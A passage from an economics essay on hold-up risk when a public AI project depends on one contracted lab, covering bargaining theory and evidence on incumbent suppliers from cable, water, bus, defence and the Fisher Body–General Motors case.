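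Even then the threat might not work. Termination costs the lab 5 − 4 = 1. If the test costs the lab 0.8, the lab will run it, since keeping the contract leaves it with 4.2, more than the 4 it could earn elsewhere. If the test costs 1.5, the lab would rather lose the contract. The project can force only tests that matter a lot to it and cost the lab very little. If the threat is credible, the project can more easily resist the lab's demand for more money, because the lab gives up nothing it already has by dropping the demand.

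The threat also weakens as the contract nears its end. With two years left, the project's remaining surplus is 8. If the lab owned the weights and clusters, a successor would spend the first year preparing and deliver a surplus of 3 in the second, just enough to cover the cost of the move. The project would therefore gain nothing by replacing the lab, and the lab could demand the whole 8. The project would be in a stronger position if it planned to give the successor the next contract anyway, because it would then only be making the move earlier.

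### How much would the lab get?

A lab that could demand 11 wouldn't necessarily get it. Compared with termination, continuing is worth 11 to the project and 1 to the lab, so termination would lose them 12 in total. Klein (2009), in *Asset specificity and holdups*, notes that theoretical models often assume the party doing the holding up gets half of what is at stake. If the two sides split the 12 equally, each gets 6 more than its outside option, which is what it would get if the relationship ended. Renegotiation then moves 5 from the project to the lab, so the lab gets 4 + 6 = 10 instead of 5 and the project gets 9 + 6 = 15 instead of 20.

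The amount that moves is half the difference between what the two sides would lose:

- Lab owns weights and clusters: (11 − 1) / 2 = 5
- Project owns them: (6.75 − 1) / 2 = 2.875
- Second lab already running: (3 − 1) / 2 = 1

The common assumption that two sides will split the difference fits only some negotiations. Muthoo (2000), in *A Non-Technical Introduction to Bargaining Theory*, imagines Aruna, who would sell a house for £50,000 or more, and Mohan, who would pay up to £70,000. If talks might collapse for reasons neither can control, such as a sudden rise in house prices, each will insist on at least what they would get if that happened. Two equally patient and equally cautious people would then probably split the rest evenly, as in the calculation above.

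The result is different if talks end only when somebody chooses to leave. Suppose Aruna and Mohan would normally settle at £60,000. If another buyer offers Aruna £59,000, the offer is useless to her, because Mohan knows she wouldn't give up £60,000 to take it. If the other buyer offers £62,000, Mohan has to match it. Under what Muthoo calls the outside option principle, an alternative helps one side only if it is better than the deal they would get without it, and the other side then only has to match it. In Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's formal version, the two sides take turns making offers, and either can leave after refusing one. When the sides are equally patient and offers follow each other quickly, an outside option matters only if it is worth more than about half the total.

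Under this principle, the project cannot always credibly threaten to replace the lab. Suppose the lab stops work and the project stops paying while they argue, so neither gains anything until they agree. They are bargaining over 20 + 5 = 25, and an equal split would give each 12.5. If the lab owns everything, replacing it is worth only 9 to the project, less than 12.5, so the possible successor makes no difference to the split. In the other two cases, replacement is worth 13.25 and 17, so the lab has to give the project that much.

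| Amount moved to the lab | Lab owns weights and clusters | Project owns them | Second lab already running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal split of the gains from continuing | 5 | 2.875 | 1 |
| Outside option principle | 7.5 | 6.75 | 3 |

Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), in *An outside option experiment*, compared the two predictions in a laboratory and found that the outside option principle performed well against the usual method of splitting the difference. This is only modest support, because people dividing a sum of money aren't much like governments negotiating with an AI company. But the choice of rule matters for policy. If the two sides split the difference, the project gains 0.5 for every improvement of 1 in its alternative. Under the outside option principle, the project gains nothing until the value of replacing the lab passes 12.5, and gets the full benefit of improvements after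 that, so money spent on half-preparing a successor might be wasted.

The result also depends on what happens during the dispute. If the lab has to keep working at the old price, the project still gets its 4 a year and the lab still gets its 1. Muthoo calls such income during a dispute an inside option. The lab would gain nothing by holding out, so the price should stay the same. Much of the lab's power therefore comes from being able to stop or slow the work. A contract can forbid stopping, but the project may find it hard to prove that a delay was deliberate.

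The terms also depend on how impatient each side is. In the model of alternating offers, each side has a discount rate, the rate at which a settlement loses value for it over time. If the project's rate is *p* and the lab's is *l*, the lab's share of the gains approaches *p* / (*p* + *l*) when offers follow each other quickly. If the project were twice as impatient as the lab, the lab would get two thirds of the gains. With the gains of 12 from the first case, the lab would end up with 4 + 8 = 12 instead of 10, and the renegotiation would transfer 7 to it instead of 5. The most the lab could demand would still be 11.

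### Reputation

The example leaves out the dispute's effect on later negotiations, but the project might expect later contractors to be watching. When the lab asks for 5, the project is left with 15 if it gives in and 9 if it replaces the lab. If giving in would also cost the project more than 6 in later negotiations, it should replace the lab, even though it would do worse on this contract.

Schelling observes that reputation gives the advantage to whoever can point to many other negotiations. A defence ministry with hundreds of suppliers can say that a concession to one would encourage the rest to make similar demands. A project with a single contractor could make that argument much less convincingly, although the governments behind it have other suppliers. A concession would also do little harm to the project's reputation unless other suppliers learned what the lab had demanded and received,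 and much of an AI contract would probably be secret.

The lab has a reputation to protect as well. The economist Ronald Coase argued that suppliers usually refrain from exploiting their customers because they want future business. Klein (1996), in *Why Hold-Ups Occur*, accepts that this often works but says it has limits. He calls the conditions under which both sides prefer to keep their bargain its self-enforcing range. Hold-ups happen when events push the relationship outside that range, even if nobody planned this or deceived anyone. In the example, the lab could earn 4 elsewhere when the project signed the contract. If commercial demand raised that to 6, termination would leave the lab better off by 1, and the project's threat to terminate would no longer be effective.

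Klein's main example is the American car industry. In 1919 General Motors agreed to buy all its closed car bodies from Fisher Body for ten years, at cost plus a margin. The promise protected Fisher, which was about to build a lot of new capacity for this one customer. In 1922 General Motors asked for new body plants next to its own assembly plants. Fisher resisted, and General Motors couldn't threaten to buy elsewhere because it had signed away the right. General Motors paid for half of the new capital while the pricing formula stayed the same, which made Fisher considerably more profitable.

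Economists still dispute the facts of this case. But on Klein's account, Fisher built all the new plants of 1922–24 where General Motors wanted them, so an outsider would have seen cooperation. Similarly, a lack of open conflict between a project and its lab wouldn't mean that the project was getting its way.

### Is the buyer serious?

The lab can't be certain what the project would do. Governments sometimes act out of anger or to keep a promise to voters, so a lab that knew termination would be bad for the project might still fear it. In Schelling's illustration, a man who says he will stab himself on the porch unless someone gives him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

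In the example, such fear would have to be very strong to deter the lab. Suppose the lab asks for an extra 5 and thinks the chance of termination is *q*. It gets 10 if the project gives in, 4 if the project terminates, and 5 if it asks for nothing. The lab does better by asking as long as 10(1 − *q*) + 4*q* is greater than 5, which holds when *q* is below five sixths, or about 83%. The threshold is this high because a lab that loses the contract ends up only 1 worse off than if it had asked for nothing. If it could earn nothing elsewhere, it would stop asking once the chance passed 50%. A reputation for being unpredictable therefore helps the project much more against a lab that needs the contract.

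Leaders can make their resolve more believable by ensuring that backing down would hurt them. Muthoo gives the example of a government that arouses public opinion before a negotiation so that it has little room to make concessions. The side that would be hurt more by backing down usually gets the better deal. If both sides do this and their demands conflict, they may reach no deal. A head of government who had publicly promised to dismiss a lab over a missed test would have a stronger bargaining position, but might have to carry out a termination that nobody wanted.

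A threat to terminate is less believable when its conditions are vague. Schelling notes that once a threat has failed, both parties have an interest in avoiding the threatened action. If the contract allowed termination for "inadequate attention to safety", the project and the lab could agree after almost any incident that the attention had been adequate. In 1950 the American agency that ran the Marshall Plan announced that it would give more aid to countries with sound policies and less to the others. This was implausible because the agency hadn't settled how much each country would otherwise receive, so nobody could have told afterwards whether it had cut a country's aid.

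Smaller threats are easier to believe. A country might not take seriously a threat to end its aid altogether, because doing so could be so painful for both governments. A small cut for each small misuse is more plausible, and after a few cuts the recipient has good reason to expect the next. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalled that such ideas came up continually in practice during five years of work on aid and military negotiations. A project could similarly withhold part of a payment for each late test.

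If termination is the project's only penalty, a lab can also divide its demands into steps too small to justify it. It might postpone one test by a week, shorten another and leave a third to a junior team. Preventing any single step would be worth less than 11 to the project, and by the time the steps added up to more than that, the project would already have accepted most of them.

### Delay and deadlines

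The one-year gap in the example assumes that the project's staff start work on the transfer at once. They may delay if they expect their leaders to settle with the lab, because preparing for a successor would then seem like wasted effort. Some Pentagon users put off a similar change during the 2026 dispute with Anthropic. If the delay stretched the gap to eighteen months, replacement would be worth 3.5 × 3 − 3 = 7.5 instead of 9, and the lab could demand 12.5. Expecting a settlement would then make one more likely. A lab that works with the staff every day would probably notice that nobody was preparing to replace it.

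A race with another country or company could make the gap much more harmful. The example counts a missing year as a loss of 4, the surplus the project would have had. If falling a year behind a rival did a further 9 of damage, replacement would be worth nothing and the lab could demand the full 20. If the project owned the weights and clusters and the gap lasted only three months, the same rate of damage would add 2.25, raising the limit from 6.75 to 9.

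The race would also put pressure on the lab, because its competitors would move ahead during the dispute. Bargaining power depends on which side would lose less by waiting. Muthoo mentions that Margaret Thatcher's government had Britain's Coal Board build up a year's stock of coal before the government took on the miners' union. A project's nearest equivalent would be a finished model that it could run without the lab's help. Its users could rely on that model during a dispute, though at the present pace of development it would soon fall behind newer ones.

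### When the buyer is many states

The numbers so far are for a project with a single decision-maker. A joint project would have many member governments, and they wouldn't gain or lose equally from replacing the lab. Even if replacement were better for the members overall, a state that hosted the lab's data centres might prefer almost any settlement. The lab would then need to satisfy only enough states to prevent a decision.

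In one case, seven European NATO countries were due to buy the A400M, a military transport aircraft, from Airbus. In spring 2009, according to The Independent, a missed deadline put Airbus in breach of contract, and the governments entered a standstill agreement. FlightGlobal's *A400M negotiations on hold as termination deadline looms* reported that Airbus's parent company, EADS, thought it "very unlikely" that the governments would use their right to seek termination. EADS had an interest in saying so, but the governments did not use that right.

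By early 2010 an independent audit had estimated cost overruns of up to €11 billion, and Airbus was setting a deadline for the governments to share them. EADS (2010) announced the resulting agreement in principle that March. The governments would:

- raise the contract price by €2 billion
- drop all claims to damages for the current delays
- provide another €1.5 billion in return for a share of future export sales
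- pay part of the price earlier than planned.

DW's *A400M woes* (2010) reported that, after the two sides had agreed on the €3.5 billion, EADS had wanted to reopen the price-inflation clause and put off installing some complex equipment. The seven governments refused to negotiate further about funding, and their contribution came to about a third of the highest estimate of the overrun. The case shows that a supplier in breach could publicly dismiss a collective buyer's right to leave, and that the buyer could still hold to a limit on what it would pay. It doesn't show that a single government would have terminated the contract, since that government would have needed the aircraft just as much.

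Having many members can even make a buyer more stubborn. Schelling points out that a negotiator is hard to push when bound by instructions from people who can't easily meet to change them. A lab that wanted more money from a project might have to wait for a dozen parliaments to approve it. Whether this helps the project depends on what happens when its members fail to agree. Deadlock protects the lab if the contract continues until members vote to end it, but threatens the lab if the contract lapses unless they vote to extend it. In the second case, the project also risks losing a contractor that most of its members wanted to keep.

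MacAskill's draft treaty would let the United States end the contract alone but require two thirds of the votes to hire a successor. The lab's managers would therefore have to ask whether enough other states would agree on a replacement. If they thought a third of the votes would go against any rival, they could expect the United States to hesitate before ending the contract.

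## Do incumbents usually win when a contract is competed again?

A lab's managers could judge how seriously to take a threat of replacement by looking at how often other public buyers have replaced their suppliers. Some people in contracting say that incumbents nearly always win recompetitions, while others say that incumbency is a disadvantage. Both can cite figures, because published win rates range from under 10% to over 99%.

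Almost all of these rates come from contracts that had run their full term, so they are only indirect evidence about ending a contract early, which is usually harder. They do allow a rough test of Williamson's theory, which implies that incumbents should do best where they own plant that a challenger would have to buy or duplicate, and worse where staff and equipment can easily move.

### Cable networks and water pipes

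American cable operators owned their networks. Crocker and Masten report that only 7 of 3,516 cable communities, about one in 500, did not renew with the incumbent. They read this as a sign that challengers and incumbents were not competing on equal terms. The law may also be part of the reason, since many of the renewals may not have been contested. Under the Cable Communications Act of 1984, a city could refuse to renew only if the operator had violated the franchise agreement and had been given an adequate chance to fix the violation.

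In *Cable Franchise Renewals*, Zupan (1989) tested whether operators with so little risk of losing their franchises used their position to get better terms. Zupan compared 59 renewal agreements with 66 first-time franchises that other cities awarded at about the same time. A company seeking a new franchise has no network in the city yet, so its offer roughly shows what an operator would accept under competition. If incumbents were exploiting their position, the renewals should have been noticeably worse for the cities.

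Of the six terms that Zupan examined, only channel capacity and the price of the leading pay tier differed significantly. Zupan attributed the similarity of the other terms to the operators' concern for their reputations, penalty clauses, the cities' bargaining power and the possibility that a city would take over the service.

The result is reassuring, but a sample of 125 contracts can easily miss moderate differences. The two groups of cities may also have differed in ways that affected the terms, such as size or the cost of laying cable. And households would notice the price of the leading pay tier. Still, the study is good evidence that an incumbent can be almost certain of renewal without being able to dictate the terms.

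In French water supply, the local government owns the pipes and a company runs them for a fixed period. A challenger doesn't need to buy the network, so the dispute over its value that worried Williamson shouldn't arise. Incumbents still kept 87% of renewed contracts between 1998 and 2010, according to *Contracts governing delegation of public water and sanitation services* (2013) by Onema, then France's national water agency. The figures come from surveys of local governments about 2,863 competitions, with an average response rate of 57%. Incumbents' yearly share ranged from 79% to 92% with no downward trend, although the average number of bids rose from 2.2 to 2.6.

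The price paid to the operator fell by an average of 14% at renewal. Part of this fall was probably a one-off gain from holding a competition for the first time, so it may overstate the pressure that incumbents usually face. A 1993 law had ended automatic renewal and required towns to compete these contracts. The contracts that expired in the survey period had lasted between 14 and 17 years on average, so many of them dated from before the law. Despite the average fall, the price rose in about half of the new contracts between 2001 and 2005, sometimes because the operator had taken on more work.

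Customers saw little of the saving. *Contract renewals, prices and deprivatizations* finds the same pattern in later years, using French water contracts in force between 2008 and 2018. Renewals hardly changed what customers paid, but moved part of that payment from the company to the municipality. Towns could evidently bargain with incumbents even though they seldom replaced them.

Challengers do badly even when the town owns the pipes, partly because there are few of them. Three companies served 97% of the population whose water service was in private hands. Another reason, according to the hypothesis of *Private information, competition and the renewal of delegation contracts*, is that the incumbent knows the network better. If a stretch of pipe is about to fail, the incumbent knows this and raises its bid to cover the repairs. A challenger that doesn't know may bid less and win, and then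 has to pay for the repairs. Economists call this the winner's curse, because the bidder most likely to win is the one that has most underestimated the costs. Sensible challengers therefore bid cautiously or stay away.

*Competition for the market* (Iossa, 2019), a background paper for the OECD, gives a similar example from German regional railways. The former state monopolist still ran 73.6% of the traffic in 2015. A study of tenders between 1995 and 2011 estimated that in most of them the company had significantly more precise information about future ticket revenue than its competitors. A project that owned its model weights and computing clusters could be in the same position as a French town, because other labs might hesitate to promise results with a system whose faults only the incumbent knew.

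### Federal services and satellites

In a service contract, such as running an agency's software or analysing its data, much of what the incumbent provides is staff. A challenger can plan to hire them after winning, so incumbents should have a smaller advantage than in cable television.

The most detailed count, by the market research firm Nation Analytics, covers about 250 competitive US federal service contracts and task orders worth $50 million or more from fiscal 2016. Ware's *Report looks at how companies get an edge on federal contracts* summarizes it. Incumbents won 63% of the awards, or 52% after the firm removed competitions with only one bid. In the Navy, they won 76%.

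It is unclear whether Nation Analytics calculated the 63% from all awards or only from those with an incumbent. About 14% of the opportunities were new requirements, which have no incumbent. If the 63% is a share of all awards, incumbents won 63 of every 86 they could have won, or 73%.

Agencies typically received two to five bids. If every bidder had the same chance, the incumbent would win 20% to 50% of the time, so even a 52% win rate suggests an advantage. Ware describes the incumbents' edge as slight, presumably because 52% is close to half, but half is the right comparison only when two companies bid.

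Excluding the one-bid competitions is also questionable. Preparing a bid for a large contract is expensive, and Iossa points out that companies won't spend the money if they expect a strong incumbent to win. Some one-bid awards may therefore be cases where the incumbent's advantage was so large that nobody challenged it, and excluding those would remove the best evidence of that advantage. Others may have attracted one bid because the work was unappealing or the deadline was short.

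Incumbents seem to have been losing ground in the years just before. *Brian Friel*, a 2015 Federal News Network interview with a contracts analyst of that name, gives Bloomberg Government figures showing that incumbents' win rate had dropped by more than 20 percent since fiscal 2014. Competition had meanwhile increased for the third year in a row. If the win rate started at 75%, for example, it would have fallen to below 60% if the 20 percent is a proportion, or below 55% if it means percentage points. The Nation Analytics count can't show whether the decline continued, because the two firms may not have included the same kinds of contract.

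More recent evidence of this kind is thin. Acquisition Talk's *How often do incumbent contractors win the recompete?*, a blog post from 2020, quotes a speaker on a contracting podcast who didn't know of any statistic. In the contracts the speaker had awarded, incumbents won not much more than half the time. The post adds that the contracting officer who chooses a supplier usually isn't the official who uses the service. Changing suppliers mostly disrupts the user, so the officer may be more willing to switch. In a public project, the leaders who choose a lab might likewise not be the staff who have to work with its models.

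The claim that incumbency is a curse comes mostly from space contracts. The Space Review's *Fixing the curse of incumbency*, an essay written from the contractors' point of view, cites a 2003 report by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, which said that incumbents had lost more than 90% of recent competitions for space hardware. The essay gives other estimates of the loss rate, ranging from 50% to 90%, but its author found no compiled figures on how often incumbents win.

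The essay blames the way officials compare bids. An incumbent knows what the work costs and prices it realistically, while a challenger can promise large savings. Officials have a record of every mistake the incumbent has made on the programme but no such record for the challenger. If the incumbent offers a new idea, officials wonder why it didn't use the idea earlier. Challengers for service contracts may also plan to rehire the incumbent's staff at lower pay, though experienced staff aren't always willing to move. Wolf Den Associates, a consulting firm quoted in the essay, said that incumbents who kept their contracts often had to cut their prices by 20% to 30%.

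The author has an interest in better treatment for incumbents, and the number of large satellite competitions in any period is small. These competitions also differed from the renewal of a water contract because the companies were bidding on a new design, so experience with the old one counted for less. The government chose a new contractor team with each new generation of GPS satellites, for example. A project that recompeted the work for each new generation of models might also give challengers a better chance, but a new model usually draws on the methods and data behind the last one.

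Frequent switching wasn't always good for the buyer either. New teams on the GPS programme had to learn the work, which caused delays and extra expense. On another space programme, according to the essay, the government spent billions of dollars on a new contractor before returning to the original one. A lab that knew this history could conclude that governments do sometimes replace capable incumbents and that they may regret it.

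### Measuring the incumbent's advantage

An incumbent may win because moving to another supplier is costly or because it offers the best product. *Did Installed Base Give an Incumbent (Measurable) Advantages in Federal Computer Procurement* (Greenstein, 1990) tried to separate these explanations using data on mainframe computers that US federal offices acquired between 1972 and 1983. The main analysis covers five manufacturers and between 559 and 613 purchases, depending on how it treats the machines of two companies that had left the industry.

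Greenstein gave each manufacturer a score, *u*, for each purchase. The score depended on what the office already owned and on features of the purchase, such as the size of the system and which branch of government wanted it. The probability that the office chose manufacturer *j* was then

P(*j*) = exp(*u*ⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*u*ₖ),

where the sum runs over all five manufacturers. If an office already had a system from a manufacturer other than IBM, that manufacturer's score rose by about 2.84. Its odds against any given rival were therefore about exp(2.84), or 17 times, better than they would otherwise have been.

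IBM was an exception. Surveys of private businesses found that about 90% of IBM's customers bought from it again, but among federal offices with only IBM systems the share was 56%. Some observers blamed Congress, where Jack Brooks, an influential member, supposedly made it especially difficult to buy from IBM. Greenstein found that much of the gap came from IBM's own product line. Its older 1400 series wasn't properly compatible with the 360 and 370 series that replaced it, so an office with an old IBM machine faced a difficult conversion whichever company it chose. IBM's odds were between six and seven times better if the office already had a 360 or 370, but no better if it had only older IBM machines.

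The supplier was the same in both cases and only the compatibility of its equipment differed, which suggests that much of the advantage came from the cost of converting software rather than loyalty to a familiar company. An AI lab's advantage would depend on how much of the project's own software and testing worked only with that lab's models.

The 17-fold figure needs more caution because, as Greenstein warns, the analysis can't fully distinguish switching costs from satisfaction. An office that first chose Honeywell because its machines suited the work would probably choose it again for the same reason, even if switching were free. The size of an office's investment in a manufacturer also did little to predict its next choice. That could be because most of the switching cost was a fixed expense, such as retraining staff, or because switching costs mattered little.

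London's bus market is closer to one in which companies can move their assets. Transport for London, the public authority, sets the routes and timetables and pays companies to run the buses. The companies mostly own or lease their buses, which they can sell or use elsewhere after some changes. Garages are harder to obtain, but several companies usually have one near enough to bid for a given route. The authority holds competitions every two or three weeks and publishes the winning price, so challengers have many chances to bid and plenty of information about prices.

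Iossa and Waterson (2017), in *Maintaining Competition in Recurrent Procurement Contracts*, studied 402 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which the authority put the same route out to tender twice. The same company won both times in about 300 of them, or 75%. Comparing company names alone would have given a figure of only 48% and missed more than a third of the incumbents' wins, because many apparent newcomers were the old operator under a different name or another division of the same company.

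The table compares win rates with a simple benchmark, the share that incumbents would win if every bidder had an equal chance.

| Market | Average number of bids | Incumbent's share with equal chances | Incumbent's actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| French water, 1998–2010 | 2.4 | about 42% | 87% |
| London buses, 2003–2015 | 2.85 | about 35% | 75% |
| Large US federal services, fiscal 2016 | 2 to 5 | 20% to 50% | 52% to 63% |

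The benchmark is crude because it ignores differences in quality and price, but it shows that incumbents do well even in a market as open as London's.

Iossa and Waterson also looked at what the authority paid. On average, the price per mile in the second contract was 3.8% higher than the first contract's price adjusted by the authority's own cost formula. A win by the same company raised the chance of an above-formula price by about 13 percentage points, after allowing for the number of bidders, the length of the earlier contract, the year and whether companies had bid for several routes together. Before allowing for these differences between routes, the average price was 3.4% above the formula price when the same company won and 4.2% above it when a new one did, a gap that could easily be chance.

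That is some evidence of a modest advantage that costs the buyer money. Better service could explain part of it. Customer satisfaction rose over the period, and Iossa and Waterson had too little data on the quality of individual routes to rule that explanation out. Prices were less likely to rise on routes that had gained bidders since the first competition.

Studies of road building reviewed by Iossa and Waterson suggest that an incumbent may also be at a disadvantage if most of its capacity is already committed. In California between 1996 and 1999, contractors that had committed only a small part of their capacity were about twice as likely to bid for new highway work as those that had committed most of it. In Oklahoma, companies with large backlogs bid higher prices. A lab whose engineers and chips were all busy with the project might likewise struggle to take on a larger contract, while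 a lab that had lost the first competition would have room for it.

Theory doesn't settle which effect is stronger. Tracy Lewis and Huseyin Yildirim modelled suppliers whose costs fall with practice. The suppliers bid very low at first, and then one gets so far ahead that the others are no longer a threat. Iossa, Waterson and Patrick Rey modelled a market in which the benefit of experience fades after a while, so a company has to keep bidding for and winning contracts to stay competitive. This either sustains competition or leaves one company with all the work, depending on how quickly experience fades and how much it costs to enter. Skills in training AI models probably go out of date quickly, but entry is very expensive, so it's hard to say which outcome an AI project should expect.

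### What a win rate leaves out

Some incumbents win because they have done good work. Onema thought that general satisfaction might partly explain the high renewal rate for French water contracts, fewer than 5% of which led to a conflict between the town and its operator. In London, the authority accepted a higher bid because the incumbent had performed well in 53 of the 1,065 competitions with more than one bidder. Thirty of these were in 2008, for reasons that Iossa and Waterson couldn't explain. Rewarding good work raises incumbents' win rate, but it also gives suppliers more reason to behave well.

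Flexibility may also help an incumbent win renewal. Beuve and Saussier (2021), in *Renegotiations and Renewals of Public Contracts*, studied French car parks and found that a moderate amount of renegotiation during a contract made renewal more likely, but only where officials had discretion over the award. They interpret this as evidence that the two sides had learned to adapt the contract to events. But officials with discretion may also be the easiest for an incumbent to win over. Either way, the effect would probably matter for AI, because nobody drafting a contract could foresee much of what a frontier model would do. *Contract Renewal in Urban Water Services, Incumbent Advantage, and Market Concentration* notes that earlier research found renewal more common for complex services.

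Rates also depend on which contracts the researcher counts. Suppose 100 contracts expire. The buyer extends 30 without a competition. Incumbents don't bid for 10 of the other 70, perhaps because they have done badly and expect to lose. They bid for the remaining 60 and win 36.

| What the rate measures | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Incumbent's success when it bids | 36 / 60 | 60% |
| Incumbent's share of all recompetitions | 36 / 70 | 51% |
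| Work still with the incumbent afterwards | (36 + 30) / 100 | 66% |

All three describe the same events. A lab's managers would care most about the last, because an extension keeps them in place as well as a win does. Published win rates usually leave out extensions.

The extensions can be substantial. Williams, Rose and Rehwinkel (2012), in *Competitiveness in the Services Sector*, examined the US Defense Department's service contracts for fiscal 2008, worth about $200 billion. The department awarded nearly $26 billion of this without competition, and a significant number of these awards were bridge contracts, which keep a service going for a short time between one competed contract and the next. Contracting offices said they needed them when a new competition ran late, for example because the agency hadn't finished describing what it wanted or a company had protested. An incumbent can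 therefore keep the work for a while because the buyer isn't ready to replace it.

Official records can also make competition look weaker than it was. Another $28 billion in the same data appeared to have attracted only one offer, but Williams and colleagues put the true figure at about half that. Officials had often entered "1" for research contracts even after choosing among many proposals, which explains part of the error. The accuracy of a win rate that excludes one-bid competitions, such as Nation Analytics's, therefore depends on officials having counted the bids correctly.

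Even an accurate win rate doesn't show what the incumbent had to offer to win. In Lyon, the transport company Keolis asked for €1,841 million to keep running the city's network. After a rival, RATP Développement, competed hard for the contract, Keolis reduced its bid to €1,542 million and won. The rival's bid therefore saved the city about €300 million, but the statistics record only a renewal. Yvrande-Billon (2005), in *The Attribution Process of Delegation Contracts in the French Urban Transport Sector*, uses the case to show why a count of replacements can understate competitive pressure.

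Lyon may not have been typical. In Yvrande-Billon's data for 1995 to 2002, incumbents kept 88% of the 123 French transport contracts that cities put out to competition. The operating cost of a journey rose by 21.5% between 1997 and 2002, which suggests that most incumbents weren't under the same pressure as Keolis. Yvrande-Billon blames inexperienced local officials and collusion among operators, and concludes that competition in the sector was largely a myth. So one city could be getting a much better deal than another even if both renewed with their incumbents equally often.

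A better test is whether buyers drop suppliers that treat them badly. Eshien Chong, Stéphane Saussier and Brian Silverman tested this on French water contracts in a 2015 study that Iossa and Waterson summarize. When an operator had been charging an excessive price, large municipalities were less likely to renew its contract and more likely to hire another company or change how they organized the service. In small towns, the operator's past prices made no difference to renewal. The likely explanation is that large municipalities could run the water service themselves more cheaply than small towns could, so their operators had reason to believe that they would. A public AI project would have a large budget, but unless it employed people who could train frontier models, its contractor, like a small town's water operator, would have little reason to believe that it would take over the work.

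## Do suppliers that cannot easily be replaced exploit it?

An incumbent that is almost sure to keep its contract may still treat the buyer fairly. Researchers can only tell from prices, disputes and renegotiations, which are harder to study than win rates. Quiet renegotiations leave little trace, and officials who concede better terms to a supplier seldom want to publicize it. Economists have disagreed for decades even about the case they cite most often.

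### General Motors and Fisher Body

The 1978 article by Klein, Crawford and Alchian described the dealings between General Motors and Fisher Body. Under an exclusive ten-year contract signed in 1919, General Motors paid Fisher cost plus 17.6%. Demand for closed cars then rose sharply. According to the article, General Motors became unhappy with the price, and Fisher refused to put its plants next to General Motors' assembly plants. By 1924 General Motors found the relationship "intolerable", and in 1926 it bought the rest of Fisher. Klein later added that Fisher had deliberately used too many workers and too few machines. He said the contract applied the 17.6% margin to labour but not to capital, so Fisher received $117.60 for every $100 it spent on workers.

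Coase doubted this account. As a student touring American factories in 1932, he had asked businessmen about the risk of buying equipment to serve a single customer. They replied that contracts could deal with it, for example by having the customer buy the equipment and leave it in the supplier's plant. In the 1990s Coase went back to the records with a research assistant, Richard Brooks. *The Acquisition of Fisher Body by General Motors* (Coase, 2000) lists the body plants that Fisher built between 1922 and 1925 and finds that all of them were near General Motors factories.

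Coase also found no sign that Fisher used wasteful methods, and he thought it unlikely. Fisher also sold bodies to other carmakers, so inefficiency would have hurt its business. General Motors had owned 60% of Fisher since 1919, and by 1924 three of the six Fisher brothers sat on its board. Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber (2000), in *The Fable of Fisher Body*, likewise saw trust between the companies rather than opportunism.

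Klein (2000), in *Fisher–General Motors and the Nature of the Firm*, agreed that the contract had worked well until 1924, and dated the hold-up to 1925–26. Fisher's sales of closed bodies to General Motors roughly tripled over those two years. General Motors wanted a new plant at Flint, next to its Buick factory, but Fisher preferred to keep shipping bodies 57 miles from Detroit. General Motors had to pay for the extra labour and transport, plus a 17.6% markup. Alfred Sloan, its president, testified almost thirty years later that buying the rest of Fisher had been "a must".

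Fisher also had other reasons to resist. Klein acknowledges that the contract had only about four years left, so a plant at Flint would have exposed Fisher to a hold-up by General Motors when the contract expired. Freeland (2000), in *Creating Holdup through Vertical Integration*, points out that Fisher's largest plant was in Detroit, where it had other important customers. Since 1924 the brothers' pay had also depended on General Motors' results, which gave them less reason to raise its costs, though they still held Fisher shares. Coase called the episode a normal business dispute.

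Klein later changed his account again. Organizations and Markets' *Ben Klein's Reply to Coase* (2007) quotes him accepting Coase's facts about plant locations and production methods, but not his conclusion. In *The Economic Lessons of Fisher Body-General Motors*, Klein (2007) moves the date of the hold-up to 1922, when General Motors agreed to pay for half of the new plants.

In *The holdup game*, Brooks (2020) compares this version with the contract and the minutes of a July 1922 meeting. The contract didn't settle where Fisher should build or who should pay, so it is hard to show that Fisher evaded a duty. It also let General Motors buy bodies elsewhere if Fisher rejected its orders or couldn't fill them, so General Motors was less dependent on Fisher than Klein suggests. At the meeting, Fred Fisher proposed building the plants on land belonging to Chevrolet, a General Motors division,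 and leasing them to Fisher. The others agreed that General Motors should own the plants because they thought Fisher shouldn't issue any more senior securities.

The records therefore contradict the original story about distant plants and don't support the one about wasteful methods. They confirm disputes in 1922 and 1925 over who should pay for plants that suited one customer. The minutes don't show what Fisher would have done if General Motors had refused to pay, so we can't tell from them whether Fisher was exploiting General Motors or protecting itself.

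The evidence is much better for a hold-up in 1934, when General Motors owned all of Fisher and the brothers were its employees. The Depression had wiped out their fortunes. In March, according to a letter that Freeland found in the du Pont family's papers, the six brothers said they would leave together unless they got options on General Motors shares. They had first asked for 200,000 shares at $40 and settled for 100,000. Most of the executives at the meeting thought the demand "almost a 'hold up'", but they gave in. When lawyers advised that the company couldn't legally grant the options, senior executives offered options on their own shares.

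General Motors gave in because it still didn't know how to run the body business without the brothers, who had kept it separate from the rest of the company. It also feared that they would join a competitor and take staff with them. It then spread the options over three years, retired the two eldest brothers and took over the management of the division, which it could have done years earlier. Owning the plants had not protected General Motors from the brothers' demand, and a project that owned its data centres could face the same demand from a small group of researchers.

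### Spare parts with one seller

Defence audits give firmer numbers, because the auditors could see the supplier's production costs. TransDigm is one of the Pentagon's largest suppliers of spare parts, and sells it many aircraft parts under sole-source contracts, which have no competing bidder. The Pentagon's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) published audits of TransDigm's prices in 2019 and 2021. Bloomberg Law's *TransDigm Faulted at Pentagon for $21 Million in Excess Profits* (2021) reported that the 2021 audit counted any profit above 15% as excess. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Seeks Refunds as Pressure Piles on Spare Parts Maker TransDigm* gave the total value of the contracts in each audit.

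| | 2019 audit | 2021 audit |
|---|---|---|
| Period of the purchases | January 2015 to January 2017 | Early 2017 to mid-2019 |
| Value of contracts examined | $29.7 million | $38.3 million |
| Parts with excess profit | 46 | 105 |
| Excess profit | $16.1 million | At least $20.8 million |
| Excess as a share of contract value | 54% | 54% |

By the auditors' standard, the Pentagon should have paid at most $17.5 million for the parts in the 2021 audit, less than half of what it paid. The excess on individual parts ranged from 2.8% to 3,850.6%.

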